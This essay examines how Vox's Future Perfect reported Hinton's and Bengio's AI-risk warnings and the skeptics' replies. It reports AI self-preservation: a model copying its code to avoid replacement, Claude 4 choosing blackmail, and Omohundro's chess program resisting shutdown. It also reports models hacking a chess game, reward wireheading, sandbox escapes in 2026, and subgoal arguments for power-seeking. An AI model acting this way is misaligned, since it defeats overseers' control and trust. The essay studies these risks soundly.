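# Vox's Future Perfect on Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists who warn of AI risk

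## What Hinton and Bengio said in 2023

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox. Its writers choose their subjects in the spirit of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. According to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), the section opened on 15 October 2018 with $380,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation for its first 14 months. From the first year its writers covered existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, and they included advanced AI among the causes. In the spring of 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent inventors of the technology, said publicly that they were frightened. Before then, readers could object that most of its inventors did not seem to be.

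### Two founders of deep learning

Hinton, a British computer scientist who spent three decades as a professor in Toronto, took up neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972. The idea was then in disrepute, according to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, or weight. A training procedure runs examples through the network and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its answers, without anyone writing rules into it. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, means training many-layered networks on data.

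In 1986 Hinton co-authored a well-known paper on back-propagation, a way to work out how much each weight in a neural network contributed to an error and so which way to change it. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that learned to identify common objects in photographs. Google bought their company for $44 million, and Hinton worked at Google for the next decade.

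Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He worked on attention, a technique by which a network learns which parts of its input to weigh most heavily, and which led to the design that underlies ChatGPT. ACM (2019), the main learned society for computing, gave Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun of Facebook the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for making deep neural networks a critical part of the field. (LeCun has not shared the alarm of the other two.)

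### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The pause letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), followed within weeks and was dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. They wanted the pause to be used to develop shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer*. Hinton did not sign.

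On Monday 1 May, Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times article *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* that Hinton had resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks of AI, and that a part of him now regretted his life's work. Hinton objected on Twitter the same day to the implication that he had left in order to criticize Google. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. Korn's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’* reported that he told CNN the next day that he wanted to "blow the whistle", but he was not alleging hidden misconduct by an employer. His alarm came from his understanding of how the technology works, which other experts could examine and dispute.

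The extinction statement followed on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote and circulated it. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 names that day, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) emphasized the two scientists' standing by introducing them as the two most cited computer scientists. The statement was brief and committed signatories to no probability, date or policy, which made the coalition possible. Hinton, who thought a pause hopeless, could sign beside people who had demanded one.

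### Hinton's reasons

Hinton's argument starts from the fact that a digital network stores its weights as numbers, so anyone with the numbers can run the same network on another machine. Thousands of copies can therefore study different material at the same time and then pool the changes to their weights. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 3 May, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." By contrast, a person who has learned quantum mechanics has to explain it to someone else slowly in words.

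Hinton had come to this view while working on a very different kind of computer. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) reports that in his last years at Google he was trying to build chips that store their weights in the physical properties of the circuit, much as a brain does. He called this "mortal computing". Such a machine might run on thirty watts, while a digital one needs a megawatt, but nobody could copy what it had learned, so the knowledge would be lost with the hardware. He concluded, with some regret, that digital computing might be more powerful despite the energy it wastes. It also struck him that large language models (networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word) have far fewer connections than a brain, yet by his estimate contain a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person.

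That changed his forecast. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, and that he no longer thought so. He went further with MIT Technology Review, saying the systems were "very close to it now" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He was persuaded partly by the leap in performance that came with larger amounts of data in 2022, and partly by his own use of ChatGPT. Rothman reports that Hinton typed in a joke he had made up, "Fox News is an oxy moron", and asked for an explanation. ChatGPT explained the first meaning at once and, when he pointed out the space before "moron", the pun on the drug OxyContin, which astonished him.

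A model's ability to explain a pun is weak evidence about dates, but Hinton had a general argument behind it. He thinks people who call such a model glorified autocomplete haven't asked themselves what it would take to be really good at autocomplete. He argues that a system has to understand a difficult text to predict its next word well enough, so training it to predict forces it to understand.

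Hinton's case that a clever machine could be dangerous rests on an argument about goals. He says an effective system needs to be able to set its own subgoals, the intermediate steps toward whatever its users asked for. Getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost any task, so even a system with a harmless assignment would have a reason to gather power, without malice or a survival instinct. Researchers would have to find a way to keep it from ever wanting control, and Hinton told Rothman that "nobody knows the answer".

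The system would not need a body either. Hinton said at the MIT conference that it would have learned manipulation from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli, and that even if machines cannot pull levers, they "can certainly get us to pull levers". He told CNN that he knew of very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

These steps are not equally well supported. Copying weights is ordinary engineering that developers rely on whenever they train a large model across many machines. Hinton's view of how close machines were to human intelligence in May 2023 was a judgment, and he had just said that his previous judgment was wrong by decades. The step about control is reasoning about what would be useful to a system that makes long-range plans. It gives such a system a motive to seek control but leaves open whether training will produce systems that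 act on that motive, which is where LeCun disagrees with Hinton.

### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio recorded his change of view in a series of essays on his website. In April, he explained why he had signed the pause letter in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, and wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. (A machine passes the Turing test when people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human being.) At that point he mostly feared people: propagandists who could use such systems against democracy, and companies that would race each other and drop their good habits. He said it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. Bengio, Future Perfect's most useful new witness, had not come to his concerns through effective altruism, the movement behind Future Perfect. He kept his distance from "long-termism",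 the view, common among effective altruists, that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now, and wrote that harms to people alive today were more tangible and more certain.

Bengio gives the fullest account of his earlier beliefs in his August essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He says he read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the danger of misalignment. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers intended. Bengio followed the arguments but carried on as before. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel any threat. He also assumed that the eventual technology would look quite different from current methods, which left safety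 researchers with nothing definite to work on.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but over the next month or two its successes impressed him more. Then GPT-4 showed clear progress in what psychologists call system 2, slow and deliberate reasoning rather than quick intuition, which was the ability he had expected to be missing. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had not changed anything fundamental in the design and had only used more computing power and more or better data. He had been working for over two years on a method to close the remaining gap, and if scale alone had brought the field this far, a modest new idea might be enough to close it.

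Bengio's estimate for human-level AI fell to between 5 and 20 years, "with 90% confidence". Two months earlier, his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* had given the same range as a 95% interval for superhuman AI, and had put his old estimate at 20 to 100 years. The figures vary enough that they are probably best read as rough statements of belief rather than calculations.

Most of Bengio's August essay is about what it was like to change his mind. The BBC had reported in a May headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denied having said so. He had told the BBC that the situation is emotionally challenging for someone who has built a career and an identity on the idea of doing good through science. He told TIME it was like learning that you have been building a bomb. He argues that researchers reach for reassuring arguments or look away because people want to think well of themselves,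 and says he looked away himself until 2023. He writes that he often thinks about his 20-month-old grandchild. He also writes that cognitive biases most likely still affect his new opinion.

Bengio also acknowledges that there are no statistics on machines more intelligent than people, and that no experiment can settle the matter in advance. He retells a story about the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi in 1939. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at ten percent and thought it conservative to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Bengio wants scientists to avoid claims they cannot support and decision-makers to take precautions anyway. Because his warning, like Szilard's, is an argument for precaution, showing that catastrophe is unproven is not enough to answer it.

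### How Bengio thinks a rogue AI could arise

In May, Bengio set out the danger almost as a proof in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He assumes that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence in a machine is possible. He also assumes that a computer that could learn as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it can copy itself, share what the copies learn and read the whole internet. The result would be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

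Engineers already train systems to pursue goals. Bengio infers from this and the two assumptions that someone could build a superintelligent system that acts on its own goals. Such a system would by definition be potentially rogue unless its goals firmly included human well-being, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. In his example, an AI told to fix climate change designs a virus to cut the human population, because its instructions were vague about harm and people are the main obstacle.

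Bengio grants that much of this rests on the word "could," and he describes several ways the harm might well come about. In the simplest, one genocidal person with the skill and the hardware could cause it deliberately once the recipe is widely available. He notes that users took only a few months to get around ChatGPT's built-in restrictions. Harm could also come from subgoals, as in Hinton's argument. A military system ordered to destroy an enemy's computers might come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. A system might also learn to seize control of its own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading, after experiments in which animals pressed a lever for electrical pleasure until they starved. It might then put protecting that reward ahead of whatever its makers wanted. Competition between companies and between armies also favors more autonomous systems, whatever any single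 developer would prefer.

Bengio's best analogy is the corporation. Society wants companies to provide useful goods and services, but the goal it gives them is a measurable stand-in, profit within the law. Companies exploit the gap between the two by polluting, paying the fine when that is cheaper than complying, and lobbying to change the law. More powerful companies can exploit more of these gaps. Bengio asks readers to imagine something that is smarter than the largest corporation and doesn't need human employees.

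The June essay turns the argument into a poll. Bengio asks experts for four probabilities, all on the assumption that governments bring in no relevant regulation. *A* is that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. *B* is that, given *A*, someone deliberately orders such a system to do something catastrophic. *C* is that, given *A*, someone makes one autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *D* is that existing defenses hold even so. The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

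$$P_A \times \left[1 - (1-P_B)(1-P_C)\right] \times (1-P_D)$$

The bracket is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens, if the two are independent. They probably are not, but this matters little, because each requires only one person somewhere on Earth, so the bracket will be close to 1 for most people who accept *A*. The disagreement is over *A* and *D*. With invented numbers, someone who puts *A* at 50% and *B*, *C* and *D* at 90% each gets a risk of about 5%. Lowering *D* to 50% raises the risk to about 25%. Expertise in deep learning helps in estimating *A*, but estimating *D* also requires people who know about epidemics, computer security and policing. Bengio himself says that the poll calls for knowledge well beyond AI.

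### Where the two men differed

Bengio told the Associated Press on 3 May that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton about the danger. In the same interview, which Fortune (2023) carried, he called Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" and himself more of an optimist, and worried that simply announcing doom would not help.

The pause divided them most plainly. Bengio signed while admitting that the hope of persuading the big companies was slim. Efforts against climate change look futile too, he wrote, and nobody should give them up, because every step reduces the damage. Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic" in a Reuters interview, printed in Inquirer's *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be ‘more urgent’* (2023). If Americans stopped, he told CNN, people in China would not. (He had given the New York Times a different reason for not signing, that he did not want to criticize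 Google or other companies in public before he had resigned. Both may be true.)

They drew different lessons from nuclear weapons as well. Bengio thought that countries that had regulated the bomb could reach a similar agreement on AI, and he proposed starting with a ban on giving autonomy to systems more capable than GPT-4. He also favored AI that would only explain the world and never act in it, and later founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue the idea. Hinton doubted that a treaty could work, because nobody can tell whether a company or a country is developing AI in secret. He did think that rival governments had a motive to cooperate, since an AI takeover would be bad for all of them, and he wanted much more money and effort put into the problem. But he told Reuters that with climate change "you just stop burning carbon", while it was not at all clear what anyone should do about AI.

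Hinton's regrets are less clear than Bengio's. Metz reported in May that a part of Hinton regretted his life's work. In November, Rothman reported that Hinton had no regrets and had answered a journalist's question about them with a link to Edith Piaf singing "Non, je ne regrette rien".

Hinton and Bengio had also been talking to each other, which matters to anyone counting them as separate expert witnesses. Bengio thanks Hinton for comments on a draft of the May essay, and in August he credits Hinton's lecture in Cambridge with the argument that digital machines would pass human level almost automatically. Each man reached his own verdict on ChatGPT, but the argument that a human-level machine would not stay at human level is largely Hinton's, so Bengio's endorsement is a second opinion on the same argument.

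## How Future Perfect reported the warnings and used them

When Hinton left Google, Future Perfect's writers had been making the case about AI risk for more than four years. They had relied on other sources, few of whom had helped invent the technology.

### Piper's explainer of December 2018

In *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018), Future Perfect staff writer Kelsey Piper sets out the basic position as answers to nine questions. She opens with warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk, who called AI humanity's biggest existential threat. She expects readers to find this odd, and immediately tells them that the worry has a basis in research and that prominent figures at Oxford and Berkeley share it, as do many people working in AI.

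The best-known Oxford figure is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a 2014 book on superintelligence. She cites Berkeley's Stuart Russell, whose later book Bengio read in draft, to show that experts are bad at ruling things out. Russell pointed out that Szilard thought of the chain reaction less than 24 hours after Ernest Rutherford confidently claimed that nobody would ever extract atomic energy. She takes the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, from I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. Good wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but by the end of his life he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction".

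The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument about control before Hinton put it to the public in 2023. He argued that even a program built only to win at chess has reason to acquire more computing power and to stop anyone from switching it off mid-game. As evidence from real systems, Piper cites Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, who collected cases of programs that followed their instructions in ways nobody wanted. In one case, researchers tried to teach simulated creatures to jump by scoring them on how far their feet rose above the ground, and the creatures grew into tall poles and did flips.

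Piper names neither Hinton nor Bengio. She does mention LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them a few months later, but presents him as a skeptic. She also quotes his view that people should design precautions even if an AI uprising is very unlikely and very far off. She says plainly that experts are far from a consensus, and cites an article by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who denied that experts saw superintelligence as a threat.

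So in 2018, Future Perfect uses the testimony only to show that serious people take AI risk seriously and that somebody should be working on it. Piper cites an estimate that about 50 people in the world then worked full time on technical AI safety. She concludes that, whether or not humanity should be afraid, "we should definitely be doing our homework".

She goes too far once, when she writes that most AI experts consider AI a much larger extinction risk than climate change. Her reason is that analysts of existential risk think climate change is unlikely to kill everyone. They may be right, but their view of climate change isn't evidence of what most AI researchers believed, and the claim fits badly with her own remarks about the lack of consensus.

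Piper disclosed that she had donated in 2017 and 2018 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she also cites. Her explainer appears in the AI chapter of the EA Handbook (2020), a set of introductory readings on effective altruism, the movement behind Future Perfect.

### The feature of November 2022

Piper (2022) returned to the subject in *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating*, published two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her title now attributed the fear to the people who make the technology. She began with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who had said in 2018 that AI was more profound than electricity or fire. She then listed the advances since: near-fluent machine translation, AI art that won prizes at state fairs, and a program that predicts the structure of almost any protein.

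*New AI risk intro from Vox*, a reader's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, picks out the main people the feature cites. One is John Carmack, a celebrated video game programmer who had announced that he would work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. His slogan was "AGI or bust, by way of Mad Science". Piper followed it with "This particular mad science might kill us all. Here's why." The feature uses Carmack as evidence of the ambition to build AGI, not as someone warning about it.

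The feature's technical argument again comes from Russell. If a system can adjust *n* variables but its score depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values when that improves the score even slightly. If a manager scores an automated factory on output and cost, waste in the river is one of the unscored variables, and the system has no reason to keep it low. The reader doubted that people without mathematics would follow the example, but it does show, without assuming malice, why a goal that omits something important can be as dangerous as one that includes something bad.

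By then Piper could also cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Of those who answered, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that the long-run effects of their work would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", while 25 percent put the chance at zero. The survey made it hard to claim that only a few eccentrics were worried, but it also showed that the profession was deeply divided.

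The feature ends more urgently than its earlier, modest request for homework. Piper writes that AI safety used to suffer from being about a far-off problem, but that the problem has now arrived and it's unclear whether anyone will solve it in time.

### The case for slowing down

Sigal Samuel, another of the section's writers, asked for more than research in *The case for slowing down AI*, published in March 2023, the month of the pause letter. She observed that some of the researchers most worried about misaligned AI were also building it, and proposed that they could simply "not build the doom machine", or at least build it more slowly.

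Her sources are mostly analysts. Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, Ajeya Cotra studied AI for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Helen Toner worked on technology policy at Georgetown University, and Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist who studies China. They know a good deal about forecasting and policy, the expertise her question requires, and she uses them to answer three objections.

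Many people in Silicon Valley told Samuel that progress is inevitable. Grace's reply is a list of technologies that people have held back. Biologists organized a moratorium on some early experiments with recombinant DNA, and hardly anyone pursues human cloning although it might pay. American regulators also banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year. (The last is an awkward example for her side. It proves that a regulator can stop a technology, and it also suggests how many lives that might cost.)

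A second group feared losing an arms race with China. Toner thought AI was more like electricity than a bomb, so how a country uses it matters more than who has it first. Ding thought the Chinese government might go slower than the American one because it wants technology it can control. Grace argued that winning with unsafe AI is worse than losing to a rival whose AI is safe. She added that if fear of China is all that keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down and the United States would agree. This works only if each side can check that the other has slowed down, which Hinton soon said nobody could do.

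Some developers also said they needed advanced systems to learn how to make them safe, just as people who knew only horses could not have written the rules for cars. Rosie Campbell, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, thought those people might still have come up with seat belts and agreed on which side of the road to use. Grace said researchers already had plenty to study in existing models.

Cotra proposed that developers stop making AI more powerful for five to ten years, study the systems that exist, then take a small step and wait again. She did not want a long halt followed by a sprint, because computing hardware would keep improving during the halt and progress afterwards might be more sudden than it would be now. The pause letter asked for six months, and by Cotra's reasoning what happens after a pause matters at least as much as the pause itself.

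Samuel also tried to appeal to readers who cared more about present harms. She treated an Amazon hiring program as a small case of misalignment. The program had learned to reject applicants whose résumés contained words associated with women, because it looked for people like those the company had hired before.

Hinton and Bengio don't appear in this article either. When they spoke up that spring, both supported Samuel's premise about the danger, but only Bengio supported her remedy. Hinton raised an objection about China that she had already tried to refute.

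### Bengio and Scientist AI

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit research organization. Samuel (2025), in *He's the godfather of AI. Now, he has a bold new plan*, introduced him to Future Perfect's readers as someone who had helped lay the foundation for advanced AI and had grown increasingly worried about it. AI companies had ignored the pause letter he signed and gone on to build agents, which carry out multi-step computer tasks with little supervision. Samuel presented LawZero as his backup plan.

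Samuel asked whether people should worry about superintelligence only to the extent that it has agency, meaning goals that it acts on. Bengio said yes, because a superintelligent AI need not "want" anything. His plan depends on this being true.

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio described the evidence that alarmed him. In one experiment, a model that learned it would be replaced secretly copied its code to where the new version would run. In another, a model about to lose at chess hacked the computer to win. In a third test, Anthropic's Claude 4 could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Researchers set up these tests, so they show what a model can do under pressure, not how often it happens in ordinary use. But they bear directly on whether trained systems would act on a motive to preserve themselves, which was the weakest step in the argument in 2023.

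Scientist AI is Bengio's name for a system that would understand and predict without pursuing goals. A psychologist can study a sociopath without behaving like one, and Bengio wants a machine to have the same detachment. Developers train today's chatbots to imitate and please people. Scientist AI would instead treat the fact that someone wrote a sentence as an observation, which might have many explanations besides the sentence being true. It would calculate the probability of one statement given others, and it would keep no memory between questions.

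Its first use would be as a guardrail for agents that nobody fully trusts. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action does harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if that chance is above a set threshold. If *a* is the proposed action and each *h* is one possible explanation of the situation, the estimate is

$$P(\text{harm}\mid a)=\sum_h P(h)\,P(\text{harm}\mid a,h)$$

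where *P*(*h*) is the probability of the explanation in light of everything observed.

As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose an agent has orders to free up space on a company's server and proposes to delete a folder. Scientist AI gives a 97% chance that the folder is a spare copy, and a 3% chance that it is the only copy of the customers' records. Deleting a spare does serious harm with a probability of 0.1%, and deleting the only copy does so with a probability of 90%. Then

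$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.97 \times 0.001 + 0.03 \times 0.90 \approx 0.028$$

With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. The agent then proposes to move the folder to cheaper storage. The move has a 0.01% chance of doing harm if the folder is a spare and a 2% chance if it is not. The total chance of harm is about 0.07%, so the guardrail lets the agent proceed.

The scheme could fail if Scientist AI underestimates a risk. If it had put the chance that the records were the only copy at 0.5% instead of 3%, its estimate for the deletion would have been about 0.55%, low enough to allow it, and the records might be gone. Small risks also add up. If an agent took a thousand actions as safe as moving the folder, and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one did harm would be about 50%. An agent that takes many actions would therefore need a much stricter threshold, which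 would also block more of the harmless work its owners want.

The guardrail can't stop an agent whose owner leaves the guardrail off, and the simplest route to catastrophe on Bengio's own list was someone who wants to cause one. Critics have two other doubts, which came up in Rob Wiblin's April 2026 interview with Bengio, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*. They think the method may be less sound in practice than on paper, and that it may arrive too late because the leading companies' systems improve so fast and cost so much to match. The second doubt seems more serious, since the guardrail has to understand the world roughly as well as the agent whose plans it judges.

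In January 2026, Bengio said that his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin", according to Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. He hopes eventually to build safe agents on the same foundation, with no bad intentions for a guardrail to catch.

### The argument from expert testimony

Piper and Samuel rely on the argument from expert testimony, which holds that a claim deserves belief or attention because people who know the subject assert it. Neither lays it out in steps. In its strongest form, the argument is that if ignorance, self-interest and long attachment to the idea don't explain Hinton's and Bengio's alarm, the most likely remaining explanation is that they noticed something worrying.

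Future Perfect's writers state the first premise, that these scientists know the technology. Piper appealed to AI researchers from the start, and Samuel gives Bengio's credentials before his opinions. Nobody can seriously dispute the premise as far as the workings of neural networks go. But Samuel also wrote in 2023 that current systems are black boxes even to the experts who build them. If so, the builders have limited authority on how a much stronger system would behave, whether they offer warnings or reassurance.

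The premise that Hinton and Bengio speak against their own interest is inferred from Future Perfect's coverage. Samuel comes closest to stating it when she asks whether Bengio regrets the research behind today's systems. Hinton gave up a post at Google and had no product to sell, and Bengio questioned the value of his own career. The premise was stronger for Bengio in 2023 than it is now, because he leads an organization that depends on other people sharing his concern.

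It is much harder for an outsider to tell whether a warning is sincere or marketing when it comes from someone who still works for an AI company. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale, for either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Marketing does not explain warnings from a retired professor such as Hinton, or from Coxon, who had just quit.

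Future Perfect reports in part that Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in response to evidence. Samuel describes Bengio's growing worry, but the inference that a convert is more credible than a lifelong believer is again a reconstruction. It has some force, because Yudkowsky had spent most of his career trying to persuade people of the danger, so people learned nothing new from his alarm in 2023, whereas Bengio had good reason to keep his earlier beliefs. Bengio's greater optimism in 2026 also suggests that his opinion can still change, although it was his own research that changed it. He has also continued to warn of the danger, including in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* in November 2026.

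Both men changed their minds in 2023 because AI systems had become more capable sooner than they expected. That is a good reason to revise a forecast of when capable systems will arrive, but a weaker reason to conclude that they would turn on people. For that conclusion, both men relied on reasoning about subgoals. Hinton was still relying on it in September 2026, the month he addressed a briefing for American senators. Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton said an AI might derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people.

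Piper states outright that the risk deserves serious attention, which is a modest conclusion. Samuel's conclusion that companies should slow down also depends on premises about China, regulation and the downsides of delay. A pioneer of neural networks has no special authority on those subjects.

### Which dismissals it answers

The argument is a good answer to the complaint that the warnings are science fiction. Piper had answered that complaint in 2018 by quoting Turing, who expected machines to take control at some stage. She places the passage in his paper on the Turing test, but it comes from a 1951 lecture, in which he took the image from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. A fear that appears in novels can still be reasonable, and readers can no longer dismiss it as science fiction when the people who built the systems share it.

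Citing these scientists works even better against the charge that only outsiders worry about AI. That charge was never quite true, since Russell and Krakovna were insiders, but it was plausible enough in 2018, when Future Perfect opened its case with Hawking and Musk. By May 2023, the Associated Press's *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* could report that concerns from researchers inside the field were attracting particular attention, in contrast to the alarms of Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger. *Will AI kill everyone?*, an article and video script that jai shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, stated the conclusion Future Perfect's writers had left implicit, that people can still object to the idea that AI is dangerous but can no longer call it a fringe idea that real experts ignore.

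Hinton's and Bengio's standing isn't enough to establish how large the risk is, or whether a government should spend its next dollar on preventing extinction or on fixing biased hiring programs. Nor can it settle a disagreement with someone who has the same credentials. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has called people who warn of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers". Anyone who believes Hinton because of the award has to explain why LeCun's counts for less, and can do that only by comparing their reasons.

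## The skeptics' objections and the replies

### LeCun and Ng

LeCun gave his reasons in June 2023, before a public debate in Toronto against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. He told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making jet engines safe. Nobody could have said how to do that in 1930 because nobody had built a jet engine, he argued, and nobody has yet invented the design for human-level AI. He doesn't expect it to arrive suddenly. Engineers will start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), switch them off if something goes wrong, and gradually make them smarter. If they can't make such machines safe, he said, they won't build them, just as they gave up on the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s.

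LeCun also rejects the idea that an intelligent machine would want to take over. He says people like to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals with a hierarchy, like chimpanzees and baboons. Orangutans have no such desire, he says, and the people who want to be leaders are not generally the smartest. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence brings ambition, but Hinton argues that control helps with almost any task, so even a system with no desire to dominate could have a use for it. LeCun would need to show that trained systems won't pick up control as a subgoal. He instead proposed a safer design of his own, but admitted that he had not built it and did not know if it worked.

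Though known as a skeptic, LeCun called chatbots like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" and said they would still be unsafe if scale alone took them to human-level intelligence. He didn't believe it would, because he thought they lacked essential components, and he bet that something more controllable would replace them within five years. Much of his disagreement with Hinton was therefore about a forecast. The bet has eighteen months to run, and the leading systems are still large language models, though their developers have made substantial additions, including training in step-by-step reasoning. LeCun may still be right, but his reassurance depends on that forecast.

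Sandboxes have proved less secure than LeCun suggested. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems without permission, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. LeCun could answer that engineers normally improve systems by fixing what fails. That works as long as the failures stay small enough to learn from, and Hinton and Bengio doubt that they will.

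Tegmark, who helped lead the campaign for the pause letter, replied in an interview with The Hub to the claim that nobody will want dangerous machines. He thinks competition is enough to make people hand over control even if nobody wants to, because a company with a human chief executive will lose to one run by an AI, and an army with human generals will lose to one with AI generals. Nuclear cars are a poor precedent because a country that went without them lost nothing.

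LeCun says that criminals and terrorists will have less powerful AI than good people, who are more numerous and better funded. As an example, he points out that social media companies already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda. In Bengio's formula from June 2023, this argument amounts to a high value for *D*, the chance that existing defenses hold. With the invented numbers used earlier, raising *D* from 90% to 99% cuts the risk from about 5% to about 0.5%, so the result depends heavily on whether LeCun is right. His example doesn't settle that, because missing one case in a hundred is good for a propaganda filter but not good enough for a defense against engineered viruses.

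Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, wrote *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to his readers, a week after the extinction statement. He said he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He cited Chris Manning, who thinks a large, quiet majority of the field doesn't share the fear, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks every new technology sets off a moral panic. For example, people once feared that elevators caused brain fever, and called the car "the devil wagon".

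A list of false alarms is weak evidence because it leaves out the alarms that proved justified. Ng himself noticed that prominent scientists had joined in this time. He also said he felt obliged to keep an open mind and was looking for people who could explain the danger to him. Bengio had published a step-by-step explanation two weeks earlier, and Ng's letter doesn't dispute any of the steps.

The disagreement between LeCun and Hinton weakens the warning but doesn't cancel it. If two equally qualified engineers disagree about whether a bridge will hold, a driver still has some reason to take another road.

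### Reasons instead of credentials

Some people who worry about AI risk don't want to base their case on famous names. The editors of Asterisk, a magazine, began commissioning an issue on AI in January 2023 and expected to spend it persuading people that there was a problem. By June, Hinton and Bengio had warned of the risk and, as the editors put it, "our moms are scared". Even so, in *Why Worry?* the editors declined to offer "some computer science professors and tech CEOs say so" as a reason to take the risk seriously.

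The editors argued that AI systems had become more capable for a decade as developers used more computing power, and that nothing suggests human intelligence is the ceiling. Because people are bad at predicting technology more than a few years ahead, the editors thought the most reliable method was to extend current trends, which point to machines that match or exceed people within our lifetimes. They added that this could turn out harmless if the trend breaks, the machines have no goals of their own, or politicians and executives are sensible about what they delegate.

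This is a better standard than counting Turing Awards, but few readers can meet it without help. The editors sent readers to "many different experts" for the full case. A reader who can't judge whether more computing power will keep producing more capable systems has to trust someone who can. Piper at least gave reasons as well as names in 2018. A reader who disregarded Hawking and Musk could still consider the example of a chess program that resists being switched off.

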